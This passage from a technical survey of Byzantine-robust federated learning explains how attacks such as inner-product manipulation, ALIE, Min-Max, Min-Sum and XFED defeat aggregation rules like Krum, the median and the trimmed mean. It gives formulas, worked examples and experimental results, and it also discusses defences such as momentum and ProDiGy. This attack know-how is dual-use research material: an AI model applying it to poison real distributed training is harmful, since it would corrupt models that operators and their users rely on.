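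### Making Krum choose an attacker

Krum scores each vector by summing its distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. Attackers that send identical vectors are one another's nearest neighbours, at distance zero. If $n = 2f+3$, the smallest $n$ Krum allows, each attacker's neighbours include the $f-1$ other attackers, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. An honest client's score is the sum of $n-f-2$ positive distances.

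The second theorem in *Fall of Empires* turns this into a condition. It makes the following assumptions, in addition to a common expectation and $n = 2f+3$:

- Every honest gradient is within $\lVert\bar g\rVert$ of $\bar g$.
- Any two honest gradients are at least $\beta$ apart, with $\beta \ge \varepsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert$.
- The number of honest clients satisfies $h > \dfrac{2(\varepsilon+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 2$.

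The first assumption implies that an attacker's two honest neighbours are at most $(2+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar g\rVert$ away, so the attacker's score is at most $2(2+\varepsilon)^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. It also implies that every honest gradient is at least $\varepsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert$ from the attackers, and the second assumption implies that honest gradients are at least that far from each other. An honest client's score is therefore at least $(h-2)\,\varepsilon^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. By the third assumption, this is larger than the attacker's score, so Krum returns $-\varepsilon\bar g$.

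The condition on $h$ is strict when $\varepsilon$ is small. It requires more than 884 honest clients at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, more than 52 at 0.5 and more than 20 at 1. The paper's experiments had 14 honest clients, so the theorem does not cover any of the values of $\varepsilon$ that defeated Krum in those experiments.

A rougher calculation comes closer to those experiments. In a model with very many parameters, independent noise leaves honest gradients at nearly equal distances from one another. Each pair is then a little over $2V$ apart in squared distance, and each honest gradient is at about $V + (1+\varepsilon)^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ from $-\varepsilon\bar g$. For 14 honest and 11 Byzantine clients, an attacker's score contains two distances of the second kind, while an honest client has to add up twelve distances. Krum then chooses an attacker whenever

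$$(1+\varepsilon)^2\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 < 11.9\,V .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is enough for $V$ to exceed $0.10\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. The threshold rises to $0.19\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $0.34\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ at 1 and about $10\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ at 10. Noise alone can hardly reach the threshold at $\varepsilon = 10$, because the honest mean also contains some of the noise. Even with a true gradient of zero, $V$ would be only about $13\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$.

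### A worked example with nine clients

Six honest clients and three attackers each send one number. *Fall of Empires* uses the honest values $A = \{0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38, 0.5\}$, whose mean is 0.217. The set $B = \{-0.5, -0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9\}$ has the same mean but is more spread out. The variance $V$ is 0.7 times the squared mean in $A$ and 5 times the squared mean in $B$. The honest mean is positive in both sets, so a negative aggregate moves the model in the wrong direction.

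| Honest values | Attackers send | $\varepsilon$ | Krum | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | −0.1 | 0.46 | **−0.1** | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| $A$ | −1 | 4.6 | 0.14 | 0.02 | **−0.19** |
| $B$ | −0.1 | 0.46 | **−0.1** | **−0.1** | 0.11 |
| $B$ | −0.8 | 3.7 | **−0.5** | **−0.2** | **−0.12** |
| $B$ | −1 | 4.6 | 0.3 | **−0.2** | **−0.19** |

Krum uses four neighbours here. In the first row, an attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers and the honest clients at 0 and 0.02, so its score is $0 + 0 + 0.1^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.0244$. The best honest client is at 0. Its nearest neighbours are the client at 0.02 and all three attackers, so its score is $0.02^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0304$. Krum selects an attacker by a narrow margin, partly because the attackers are near the honest clients. When the attackers move to −1, their score rises to 2.04, while the honest client at 0.14 scores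 0.106.

For honest values $A$, Krum returns the attackers' number whenever they choose one between −0.04 and −0.22. The mean turns negative only if their number is below −0.43, which is too far from the honest values for Krum to select. No single number therefore defeats both rules, and the ones Krum selects only slow training under plain averaging. The median stays at 0.02 for any negative number, which has the right sign but makes the step less than a tenth as long as it should be.

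None of the theorem's three extra conditions holds in this example. The client at 0.5 is too far from the mean, two honest clients are only 0.02 apart, and six honest clients are too few. Krum still fails, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary.

The wider set removes the trade-off. Krum returns a negative number for any attack between 0 and −0.99, and the median does so for any negative attack. The mean reverses beyond −0.43, so any attack between −0.43 and −0.99 defeats all three rules. At −0.8, Krum returns −0.5, which is an honest client's value, so the server steps in the wrong direction even though it has rejected every attacker's vector. Krum selects this unusual client because the attackers are close enough to give it the lowest score, 0.36, compared with 0.45 for the attackers and at least 0.79 for everyone else.

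### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested both attacks on a small convolutional network with 25 clients, each using minibatches of 50 images. They began the attack after training had made some progress, at the 100th epoch in one set of runs. They averaged the results over ten repetitions. In each round, the attack replaced 12 of the 25 gradients, chosen at random, when the server used the median, and 11 when it used Krum.

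| Rule | $\varepsilon$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 12 Byzantine | 10 | Fails |
| Median, 12 Byzantine | 0.1 | Fails |
| Median, 12 Byzantine | 0 | Training stops making progress |
| Median, 12 Byzantine | −10 | Median withstands the attack |
| Krum, 11 Byzantine | 0.1 | Fails |
| Krum, 11 Byzantine | 0.5 | Fails |
| Krum, 11 Byzantine | 1 | Fails |
| Krum, 11 Byzantine | 10 | Krum withstands the attack |

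The result at $\varepsilon = 0$ surprised them, because clients that send zeros do not push the model in any direction. They suggested that such vectors make the aggregate noisier. The median formula above offers a more direct explanation. With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is exactly zero in every coordinate where the honest values include both signs. This is probably true of most coordinates late in training, so the model hardly moves. At $\varepsilon = -10$ the attackers exaggerate the true gradient, so at worst the median points in the right direction but is too large.

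Krum's results fit the rough calculation. The three values of $\varepsilon$ that defeated it require $V$ to be only a tenth to a third of $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, which is easy to reach with minibatches of 50. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 would require gradients that are almost pure noise.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects the damage as well as the chance of selection. When Krum returns $-\varepsilon\bar g$, the server moves the model in the direction that increases the loss, with a step $\varepsilon$ times the normal size, so an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is slow. A larger $\varepsilon$ does more harm per round. However, as the loss rises, the gradient generally grows relative to the noise, and Krum may return to selecting honest vectors. This should take longer when $\varepsilon$ is small.

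The Byzantine shares in these tests, 48% and 44%, are close to the theoretical maximum. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, no rule can have a robustness coefficient below 12, so every rule loses its guarantee once $V$ exceeds a twelfth of $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. The experiments show that the median and Krum can fail within the limits their designers allowed, but not how well they perform against a few compromised clients.

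### Why earlier tests had missed the problem

Krum had already passed a test against almost the same attack. Its designers tested it against attackers that sent the opposite of the gradient, but *Fall of Empires* points out that they "scaled [it] to a large length". Xie, Koyejo and Gupta had done the same in their earlier paper, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), where 6 of 20 clients sent the negated sum of the honest gradients multiplied by $10^{20}$, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of $1.4 \times 10^{21}$. The mean failed, but Krum reached the same accuracy as the best rules, though it converged more slowly.

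Both tests used attacks large enough to ruin the mean, a natural choice for showing why the mean needs replacing. In the worked example, this amounts to trying −1 against honest values $A$ but never −0.1. Krum rejects the long vectors because of their length, so the tests did not examine its weakness against shorter ones.

The median had withstood a different attack when Yin and colleagues analysed it in 2018. They had some clients train on labels in which each digit $y$ was replaced by $9-y$. An effective attack puts all the false values on the same side of the honest ones in each coordinate. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta think it very likely that the gradients from the altered labels fell on both sides and so largely cancelled in the ranking.

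Experimenters now usually search for $\varepsilon$ instead of fixing it. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) repeats the search in every round and uses the value that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. This is a stronger test than a fixed $\varepsilon$, but because the search maximizes distance, it can select a long aggregate that points roughly the right way over a short one that points backwards, even though the short one may do more harm.

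### When clients hold different data

Both theorems assume that all honest gradients have the same expectation, so neither covers heterogeneous data as stated. Some of the reasoning still applies, because the inequality behind the median theorem holds for any list of numbers, and Krum's scores depend only on the vectors the server receives, whether noise or differences in client data made them differ. The attack therefore works in any round where the spread is large enough.

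Other parts do not carry over. Krum's theorem requires every honest gradient to be within $\lVert\bar g\rVert$ of the mean, a condition that clients with very different data will often violate. The theorems also don't describe what happens over many rounds, where the source of the spread matters a great deal. If the values in $B$ come from minibatch noise, a different honest client is at −0.5 each round. If they come from differences in client data, the same client is at −0.5 every round, and the server keeps fitting the model to that client at the others' expense. Because the theorems don't cover this case, the evidence has to come from experiments.

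Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) report the clearest results, in *ProDiGy*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, on identically distributed data and on a split at $\alpha = 0.1$. They searched for $\varepsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1 in one attack, and between 10 and 100 in the other. Before applying the median or Krum, the server used nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which replaces each vector with the average of the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including itself. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for FedSGD without momentum.

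| Data | Rule | No attack | $\varepsilon \le 0.1$ | $\varepsilon$ from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Mean | 78.31 | 75.07 | 10.00 |
| Identical | NNM, then median | 78.54 | 72.25 | 77.52 |
| Identical | NNM, then Krum | 78.29 | 72.22 | 77.42 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | Mean | 59.34 | 54.07 | 10.00 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | NNM, then median | 60.02 | 23.40 | 57.05 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | NNM, then Krum | 59.56 | 16.60 | 57.28 |

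As in the worked example with honest values $A$, small vectors barely affect the mean, and large ones destroy it but not Krum. The small attack harms Krum more when client data are heterogeneous. Krum loses about 6 percentage points with identical data and 43 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

The median behaves like Krum here, contrary to what the theorem for the plain median would suggest, probably because of mixing. A vector such as $-100\,\bar g$ is far from every honest gradient, so the seven vectors closest to an honest client are normally the seven honest ones. Every honest client's average then equals $\bar g$, and so does the median. A vector such as $-0.1\,\bar g$ is nearly zero. If the clients' gradients have little in common, each is closer to zero than to the others, and all three attackers enter every honest client's average. That leaves room for only three other honest gradients, which will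 tend to be the shortest. The server's update therefore gives too little weight to clients with long gradients, typically those whose data the model fits worst. Ergisi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain how vectors so close to zero do so much damage.

Momentum did not help against the small attack, which still held Krum to 16.66% accuracy and the median to 26.89% at $\alpha = 0.1$. This would be expected if the attack exploits differences between clients' data rather than noise. Taking ten local steps per round helped more. Under FedAvg without momentum, both rules kept 53 to 54% accuracy against the small attack, compared with 74 to 77% with no attack.

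Results can also vary greatly between runs. Ergisi and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. Krum with mixing averaged 26.19% accuracy against the small attack, with a standard deviation of 31.68 points, so it must have failed in some runs and mostly withstood the attack in others. Against large vectors it averaged 81.80%, with a standard deviation below one point.

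IPM remains a problem when the Byzantine share is lower. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it with 5 attackers among 25 clients, on handwritten digits sorted by label among the honest clients, and judged it much stronger than on identically distributed data. Momentum alone was not enough in their tests either, but accuracy improved when the server also used bucketing, which averages random pairs of vectors before applying the rule. Averaging brings the honest vectors closer together, but it also lets each attacker contaminate a pair.

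The ProDiGy rule targets the attackers' identical vectors, which make IPM effective against Krum. It weights each client by the product of two scores. The first rewards closeness to other clients but ignores the $f-1$ nearest, so a group of $f$ colluding attackers gains nothing from being close together. The second is the spread of a client's $f$ nearest vectors, counting its own, divided by the length of their mean. If $f$ attackers send identical vectors, the spread is zero, so their weight is zero. At $\alpha = 0.1$, ProDiGy reached 55.79% against small vectors and 57.79% against large ones, compared with 58.40% without an attack.

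Attackers who know the rule could stop sending identical vectors. The second score divides by the length of the group's mean, and $-\varepsilon\bar g$ is very short when $\varepsilon$ is small, so even slight random differences between the attackers' vectors would give them a high score. Their vectors would stay almost as close to those of the honest clients. Ergisi and colleagues did not test this and leave the best strategy for colluding attackers to future work.

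## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest gradients

Inner-product manipulation with a small $\varepsilon$ gets past Krum because the false vectors are no further from the honest gradients than the honest gradients are from one another. In several other attacks, the attackers estimate how much honest gradients differ, then shift the aggregate as far as they can while keeping their own vectors within that spread.

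### A small shift in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, challenged the assumption that an attacker must change some parameters by a lot to do harm. In each round of their attack, ALIE, the Byzantine clients take four steps:

1. They compute gradients honestly on their own data and use them to estimate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of every coordinate $k$.
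2. They count how many honest clients they would need to add to their own number to make a majority, $r = \lfloor n/2 + 1\rfloor - f$.
3. They find the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-r)/n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.
4. They all send $\mu_k + z\sigma_k$ in every coordinate.

The attackers need $r$ honest clients to form a majority with them. If at least $r$ honest values lie beyond the attackers' value, the median is the attackers' value. Baruch and colleagues give the example of 50 clients, 24 of them Byzantine, where a majority is 26 and so $r = 2$. Then $(50-2)/50 = 0.96$, and a table of the normal distribution gives $z = 1.75$.

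That figure is a little too high, because only the 26 honest clients can lie beyond the attackers, and 4% of 26 is about one client, not two. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that divides by the number of honest clients, which yields $z \approx 1.43$ here. The error only slightly weakens the attack against the median, because if the attackers overshoot, the median depends on the highest honest values, which are themselves far from the mean.

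A coordinate changes sign when the shift is larger than the mean and points the other way. If the honest mean is negative, the attackers' value is positive when

$$z\,\sigma_k > |\bar g_k| .$$

For example, if the honest values average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, attackers with $z = 1.75$ send 0.075. Where the honest mean is positive, the shift only lengthens the step. ALIE ignores the sign of the mean, so its vector need not have a negative inner product with $\bar g$, unlike the vector used in inner-product manipulation. The attack does harm because the shift is the same every round, while honest noise mostly cancels over time.

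Suppose the aggregation rule returns the attackers' vector every round and their estimates are exact. The model then stops moving only where $\bar g_k = -z\sigma_k$ in every coordinate. The variances $\sigma_k^2$ add up to $V$, so at that point

$$\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 = z^2 V .$$

Training settles away from the minimum, and the spread of the honest gradients determines how far away.

The same vector can be used against Krum. Its squared distance from an honest gradient averages $(1+z^2)V$, while the squared distance between two honest gradients averages about $2V$. At $z = 1$ the attackers' vectors are therefore as close to the honest gradients as those gradients are to each other, and the distance between the attackers' own vectors is zero because they are identical. A single client could send the false vector, because Krum returns only one client's vector, but several clients would still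 have to supply the estimates.

### Experiments with ALIE

Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients with identically distributed data. Without an attack, their networks reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. To learn how large a shift does harm, they first moved every client's parameters by the same number of standard deviations and averaged the results. A shift of one standard deviation lowered accuracy to 82.4% on MNIST and 20.9% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, on which clients' parameters vary more, so a standard deviation is a larger change.

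They then tested several defences, including Bulyan. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ vectors, then, for each coordinate, averages the $n-4f$ selected values nearest the median. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 20% of the clients were Byzantine and $z$ was 1. The drops in accuracy below are relative to 59.6%.

| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | about 43% |
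| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

With Krum, Byzantine clients making up a fifth of the total did as much damage as an entirely Byzantine set of clients had done in the preliminary test. This would be expected if Krum chose the attackers' vector in nearly every round. Even with 5% of clients Byzantine, the model trained with Krum lost 33% of its accuracy. These figures may understate the harm, because the server kept whichever model scored best on the test set during training.

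The ranking was the same on MNIST, with 12 Byzantine clients and $z = 1.5$. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its selection step can increase the proportion of Byzantine vectors. With 51 clients, it selects 27 vectors. If all 12 Byzantine vectors are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. On MNIST, 24% of the clients shifted their vectors by 1.5 standard deviations, so the mean moved by only $0.24 \times 1.5 = 0.36$ standard deviations. A server cannot rely on averaging, however, because a single client can set the mean to anything by sending a long enough vector. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack in which one Byzantine client sends such a vector and the others use ALIE, so the attackers don't need to know whether the server has a defence.

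These experiments used larger values of $z$ than the formula allows. For 12 attackers among 51 clients, they used 1.5, while the formula gives 0.60. The results show that moderate shifts defeat these rules, but they do not test the formula. This matters when reading papers that compare ALIE with stronger attacks, because some of them compute $z$ from the numbers of clients.

### Pushing against the expected direction

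Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the choice of false vectors as an optimisation problem to solve afresh each round. Let $\theta'$ be the model the server would produce without an attack and $\theta''$ the one it produces with it. Let $s$ be a vector of signs, with $s_k = 1$ if parameter $k$ would have risen in that round and $-1$ if it would have fallen. The attackers choose their vectors to maximise

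$$\langle s,\ \theta' - \theta''\rangle ,$$

the total movement against the expected direction. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the deviation without regard to direction. That worked about as well against Krum but much less well against the median and trimmed mean.

The attack needs to know, or guess, the aggregation rule. For Krum, one attacker sends the model $\theta - \lambda s$ and the others send models very close to it. They start with a large $\lambda$ and halve it until Krum selects the false model. Fang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the search. The false update has length $\lambda\sqrt d$, and Krum can select it only if

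$$\lambda\sqrt d \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S}{n-2f-1}} + \max_{i\ \mathrm{honest}} \lVert\theta_i - \theta\rVert ,$$

where $S$ is the lowest Krum score any honest client would have if it counted only honest neighbours. If the honest updates are all about equally far apart, the first term is close to $1.6\sqrt V$ for 20 attackers among 100 clients. The second term is the length of the longest honest update, which also tends to grow as clients differ more.

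In the best attack against the median and trimmed mean, every attacker sends a value below the lowest honest one if the parameter would have risen, or above the highest if it would have fallen. The trimmed mean discards all these false values, but it also discards the same number of honest values at the other end, leaving the average of the $n-2f$ honest values closest to the false ones. For normally distributed values and 20 attackers among 100 clients, the attack moves the trimmed mean by 0.42 standard deviations and the median by 0.32. Although the false values lie outside the honest range, the aggregate stays inside it, and how far it moves again depends on the honest spread.

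Attackers that cannot see the honest models use their own clients to estimate the signs, means and standard deviations, and send values three to four standard deviations from the mean. In one test with the trimmed mean, they guessed 72% of the signs correctly with 50 clients and 76% with 100.

The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, with moderately heterogeneous data. The table gives error rates on MNIST in per cent.

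| Model and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attackers see only their own clients | Attackers see all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Krum | 14 | 13 | 72 | 80 |
| Logistic regression, trimmed mean | 12 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| Logistic regression, median | 13 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| Neural network, Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Neural network, trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Neural network, median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

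If attackers guess the server's aggregation rule wrong, how much their attack weakens depends on the rule the server actually uses. With logistic regression and attackers who could not see the honest models, the attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 14%, probably because Krum rejects vectors that far from the rest. The attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%, well below the 23% in the table. The median was vulnerable to both attacks. The attack designed for Krum raised its error from 13% to 18%, almost the 19% in the table, and the one designed for the trimmed mean, which Fang and colleagues also use against the median, raised it to 20%.

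### Using the distances among honest gradients

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, for attackers that do not know the rule. In both, every Byzantine client sends the same vector

$$v = \bar g + \lambda u ,$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is as large as a constraint allows. Min-Max requires that $v$ be no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other:

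$$\max_i \lVert v - g_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert .$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances to the largest such sum for any honest gradient:

$$\sum_i \lVert v - g_i\rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2 .$$

All the indices run over honest clients. The Min-Sum constraint is simpler than it looks. For any vector $x$, the squared distances to the honest gradients add up to $(n-f)(V + \lVert x - \bar g\rVert^2)$. Substituting this on both sides leaves

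$$\lVert v - \bar g\rVert \le \max_i \lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert ,$$

so the attackers may go as far from the honest mean as the most unusual honest client. That distance is never less than $\sqrt V$.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried setting $u$ to the direction opposite to $\bar g$, the negative of the signs of $\bar g$, and the negative of the vector of standard deviations. The best choice varied with the dataset. On MNIST with Krum, an attack tailored to that rule raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points when it used the direction opposite to $\bar g$, and lowered it by 24.1 points when it used the negative signs. Attackers can choose $u$ by testing the attack on a small simulated system, since the direction that worked best there also worked best in the full system.

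On CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used the standard deviations for Min-Max and Min-Sum. Apart from the direction of the shift, these attacks then differ from ALIE only in $z$. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, ALIE's formula gives $z = 0.47$, whereas Min-Sum always allows at least 1. This probably explains much of ALIE's weakness in the table below, which shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on identically distributed data when attackers can see the honest gradients. The "tailored" column is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack for a known rule, which maximises $\lambda$ or the distance the aggregate moves.

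| Rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Tailored | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 45.6 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Min-Sum did more damage than Min-Max to every rule except the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that Min-Max usually permits larger perturbations, which Krum is more likely to reject but which do more harm when a rule averages them in. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the ALIE attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. The two researchers suggest that its small perturbations acted as regularisation.

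### A wider spread permits a larger deviation

All these attacks scale their deviation to the spread of the honest values, so heterogeneity lets them deviate further. The nine-client example used above for inner-product manipulation shows this effect, with the same honest values $A = \{0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38, 0.5\}$ and $B = \{-0.5, -0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9\}$. The three attackers push downwards, and ALIE's formula gives them $z = 0.76$. Negative results, in bold, move the model the wrong way.

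| Honest values | Attack | Attackers send | Krum | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | ALIE | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| $A$ | Min-Max | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| $A$ | Min-Sum | −0.07 | **−0.07** | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| $B$ | ALIE | −0.15 | **−0.15** | **−0.15** | 0.09 |
| $B$ | Min-Max or Min-Sum | −0.5 | **−0.5** | **−0.2** | **−0.02** |

ALIE slows training with the narrow set but does not reverse it. With the wide set, ALIE reverses training under Krum and the median, and the two optimised attacks reverse it even under the mean.

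Experiments mostly agree that these attacks do more harm when clients' data differ more. Fang and colleagues found that error rose with these differences under every attack except their attack on Krum, where it fluctuated. Error also rose without an attack, so the attacks don't account for all of the increase. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr excluded that part by measuring the loss of accuracy relative to unattacked training, and still found that every attack became more harmful on MNIST and Purchase.

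Krum on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, is an exception. Min-Max lowered the accuracy of MultiKrum by 79.5 points there but that of Krum by only 0.1, and Min-Sum lowered Krum's by 9.8. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the differences between clients, which let the false vectors go so far from the honest ones that Krum easily discards them. The attacks' constraints are consistent with this explanation. One very unusual honest client is enough to give Min-Sum a large radius, but Krum selects from the tightest group, so it is unlikely to select a vector that far out.

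Heterogeneity also makes it harder for attackers to estimate honest gradients they cannot see. On CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data, the tailored attack on Krum reduced accuracy by 43.6 points when attackers saw the honest gradients and by 43.1 when they used only their own. On FEMNIST, where client data differ, restricting attackers to their own gradients cut the loss from 30.0 points to 2.9. Rules that average many vectors gave less protection. Without access to the honest gradients, the tailored attack on MultiKrum still reduced accuracy by 57.1 points, and Min-Max reduced it by 79.5, as before.

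### Client-side momentum

A natural defence against attackers who hide within the spread of honest gradients is to shrink that spread. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), El Mhamdi and colleagues were the first to discuss, in 2021, how momentum computed by the clients helps some defences against both ALIE and inner-product manipulation. At the usual $\beta = 0.9$, each client sends a running average of roughly its last ten gradients.

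In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that any method that ignores which client sent which vector from round to round can fail to reach the optimum, however long it runs. With enough clients, there is always a problem on which the method's excess loss stays at least proportional to $\delta\sigma^2$ divided by the curvature of the loss. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all ignore this information.

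Two cases with 100 clients show how honest noise can hide an attack. In the first, all clients are honest, but noise makes each one send 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 1. In the second, 90 honest clients always send 0 and 10 Byzantine clients always send 10, so the true mean is 0. The server receives about 90 zeros and 10 tens each round in both cases, so a rule that ignores which client sent each vector cannot determine which mean is right. Momentum distinguishes the cases by averaging each client's vectors over rounds. In the first case, every client's average moves close to 1. In the second, the Byzantine clients' averages stay at 10 while the others stay at 0, so a robust rule can discard the Byzantine ones.

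This works only if the same clients are Byzantine throughout training. If different clients could be Byzantine each round, the impossibility result would apply to every method, including those that use momentum.

It also depends on honest clients having similar data. Suppose all 100 clients are honest, but ten hold unusual data and always send 10. The true mean is 1 again, but every client sends exactly what it sent in the Byzantine case in every round, so averaging over time cannot distinguish these ten clients from attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their later work on heterogeneous data, noting that the momentum vectors are "still heterogeneous" across clients.

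In the earlier example with minibatches of 25, half of $V = 8$ came from noise and half from differences between clients. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ reduces $V$ to 4.2, so ALIE's shift, whose length is $z\sqrt V$, shrinks by only 27%. If the clients had identical data, $V$ would fall from 4 to 0.2 and the shift would shrink by 77%.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that the final error divides in the same way. Client-side momentum reduces the error from noisy gradients, but an error floor due to heterogeneity remains. Their matching lower bounds show that a better analysis could not remove this floor. In practice, the momentum vectors may even drift apart, and *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* lists this as a way for heterogeneity to weaken or break robust aggregation.

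### Attackers that never communicate

ALIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum all need the Byzantine clients to share what they know and send matching vectors. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this is impractical on a large system. If 20% of a million clients were Byzantine, 200,000 compromised devices would have to stay in constant contact, which firewalls could detect. Their attack, XFED, could instead spread as malware that acts on each device alone. It uses only the device's own data and training code, and the sequence of global models that the server sends to everyone.

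Each attacker trains honestly to obtain $\phi_i$ and then sends

$$\phi_i - \rho\,\frac{\phi_i}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the perturbation. (A variant that uses the signs of $\phi_i$ was usually weaker.) To choose $\rho$, the attacker records how the global model changed in each of the last eight rounds. For every parameter it takes the median change plus four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds cannot distort. The length of the resulting vector is $\rho$. If the changes fluctuate randomly around zero, $\rho$ is about 2.7 times the length of a typical global step.

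Mouri and colleagues define $\phi_i$ as the locally trained model rather than the change in it, but elsewhere they describe the perturbation as a direction in gradient space. If $\phi_i$ is a gradient, XFED is sign-flipping with an automatically chosen factor whenever $\rho > \lVert\phi_i\rVert$. If $\phi_i$ is the model, the attack shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero. This would explain how attackers coordinate without communicating. They all start from the same global model, so their trained models, and hence their perturbations, point in nearly the same direction.

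Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets with 20% of clients Byzantine. The table gives the percentage points lost on MNIST, with 100 clients and identically distributed data. Attackers using ALIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum or the attack of Fang and colleagues had access to the updates of all compromised clients, and those using the last also knew the aggregation rule. SignGuard groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative entries, FLAME removes updates far from the current global model, and FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes on its own clean data.

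| Defence | XFED | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.4 | 5.0 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 85.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 21.3 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 12.7 | not tested |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 11.3 | 34.1 | 14.9 | not tested |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.2 | not tested |

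XFED outperforms other attacks mainly against defences that filter whole updates and average the rest. Against the median, trimmed mean and MultiKrum, it did about as much damage as attacks that need collusion, though it did less than the attack of Fang and colleagues against the first two. Mouri and colleagues attribute the difference to filters letting the whole of an undetected false update into the average, while rules that work on each coordinate still remove some of its values. SignGuard has a further weakness if clients send models, since shrinking every weight changes none of the signs.

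XFED also responds differently to heterogeneity. As the clients' data became more different, its damage stayed about the same against most of the defences tested with MNIST. This fits its design, because the attackers set $\rho$ from the movements of the global model. Those movements reflect what the clients' updates have in common more than how they differ, so a wider spread of honest gradients does not automatically lead to a larger perturbation.

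Two studies disagree about which of the older attacks, Min-Max or ALIE, does more damage. Both tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, 50 clients and 20% attackers that saw only their own clients' gradients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that Min-Max lowered accuracy by 38.7 points and ALIE by 19.4. Mouri and colleagues found almost the reverse, 16.0 for Min-Max and 38.6 for ALIE. But Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained for 1,200 rounds and used the accuracy of the best model from the whole run, while Mouri and colleagues trained for 255 rounds and averaged accuracy over the last tenth of them.

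## Copying one honest client: the mimic attack

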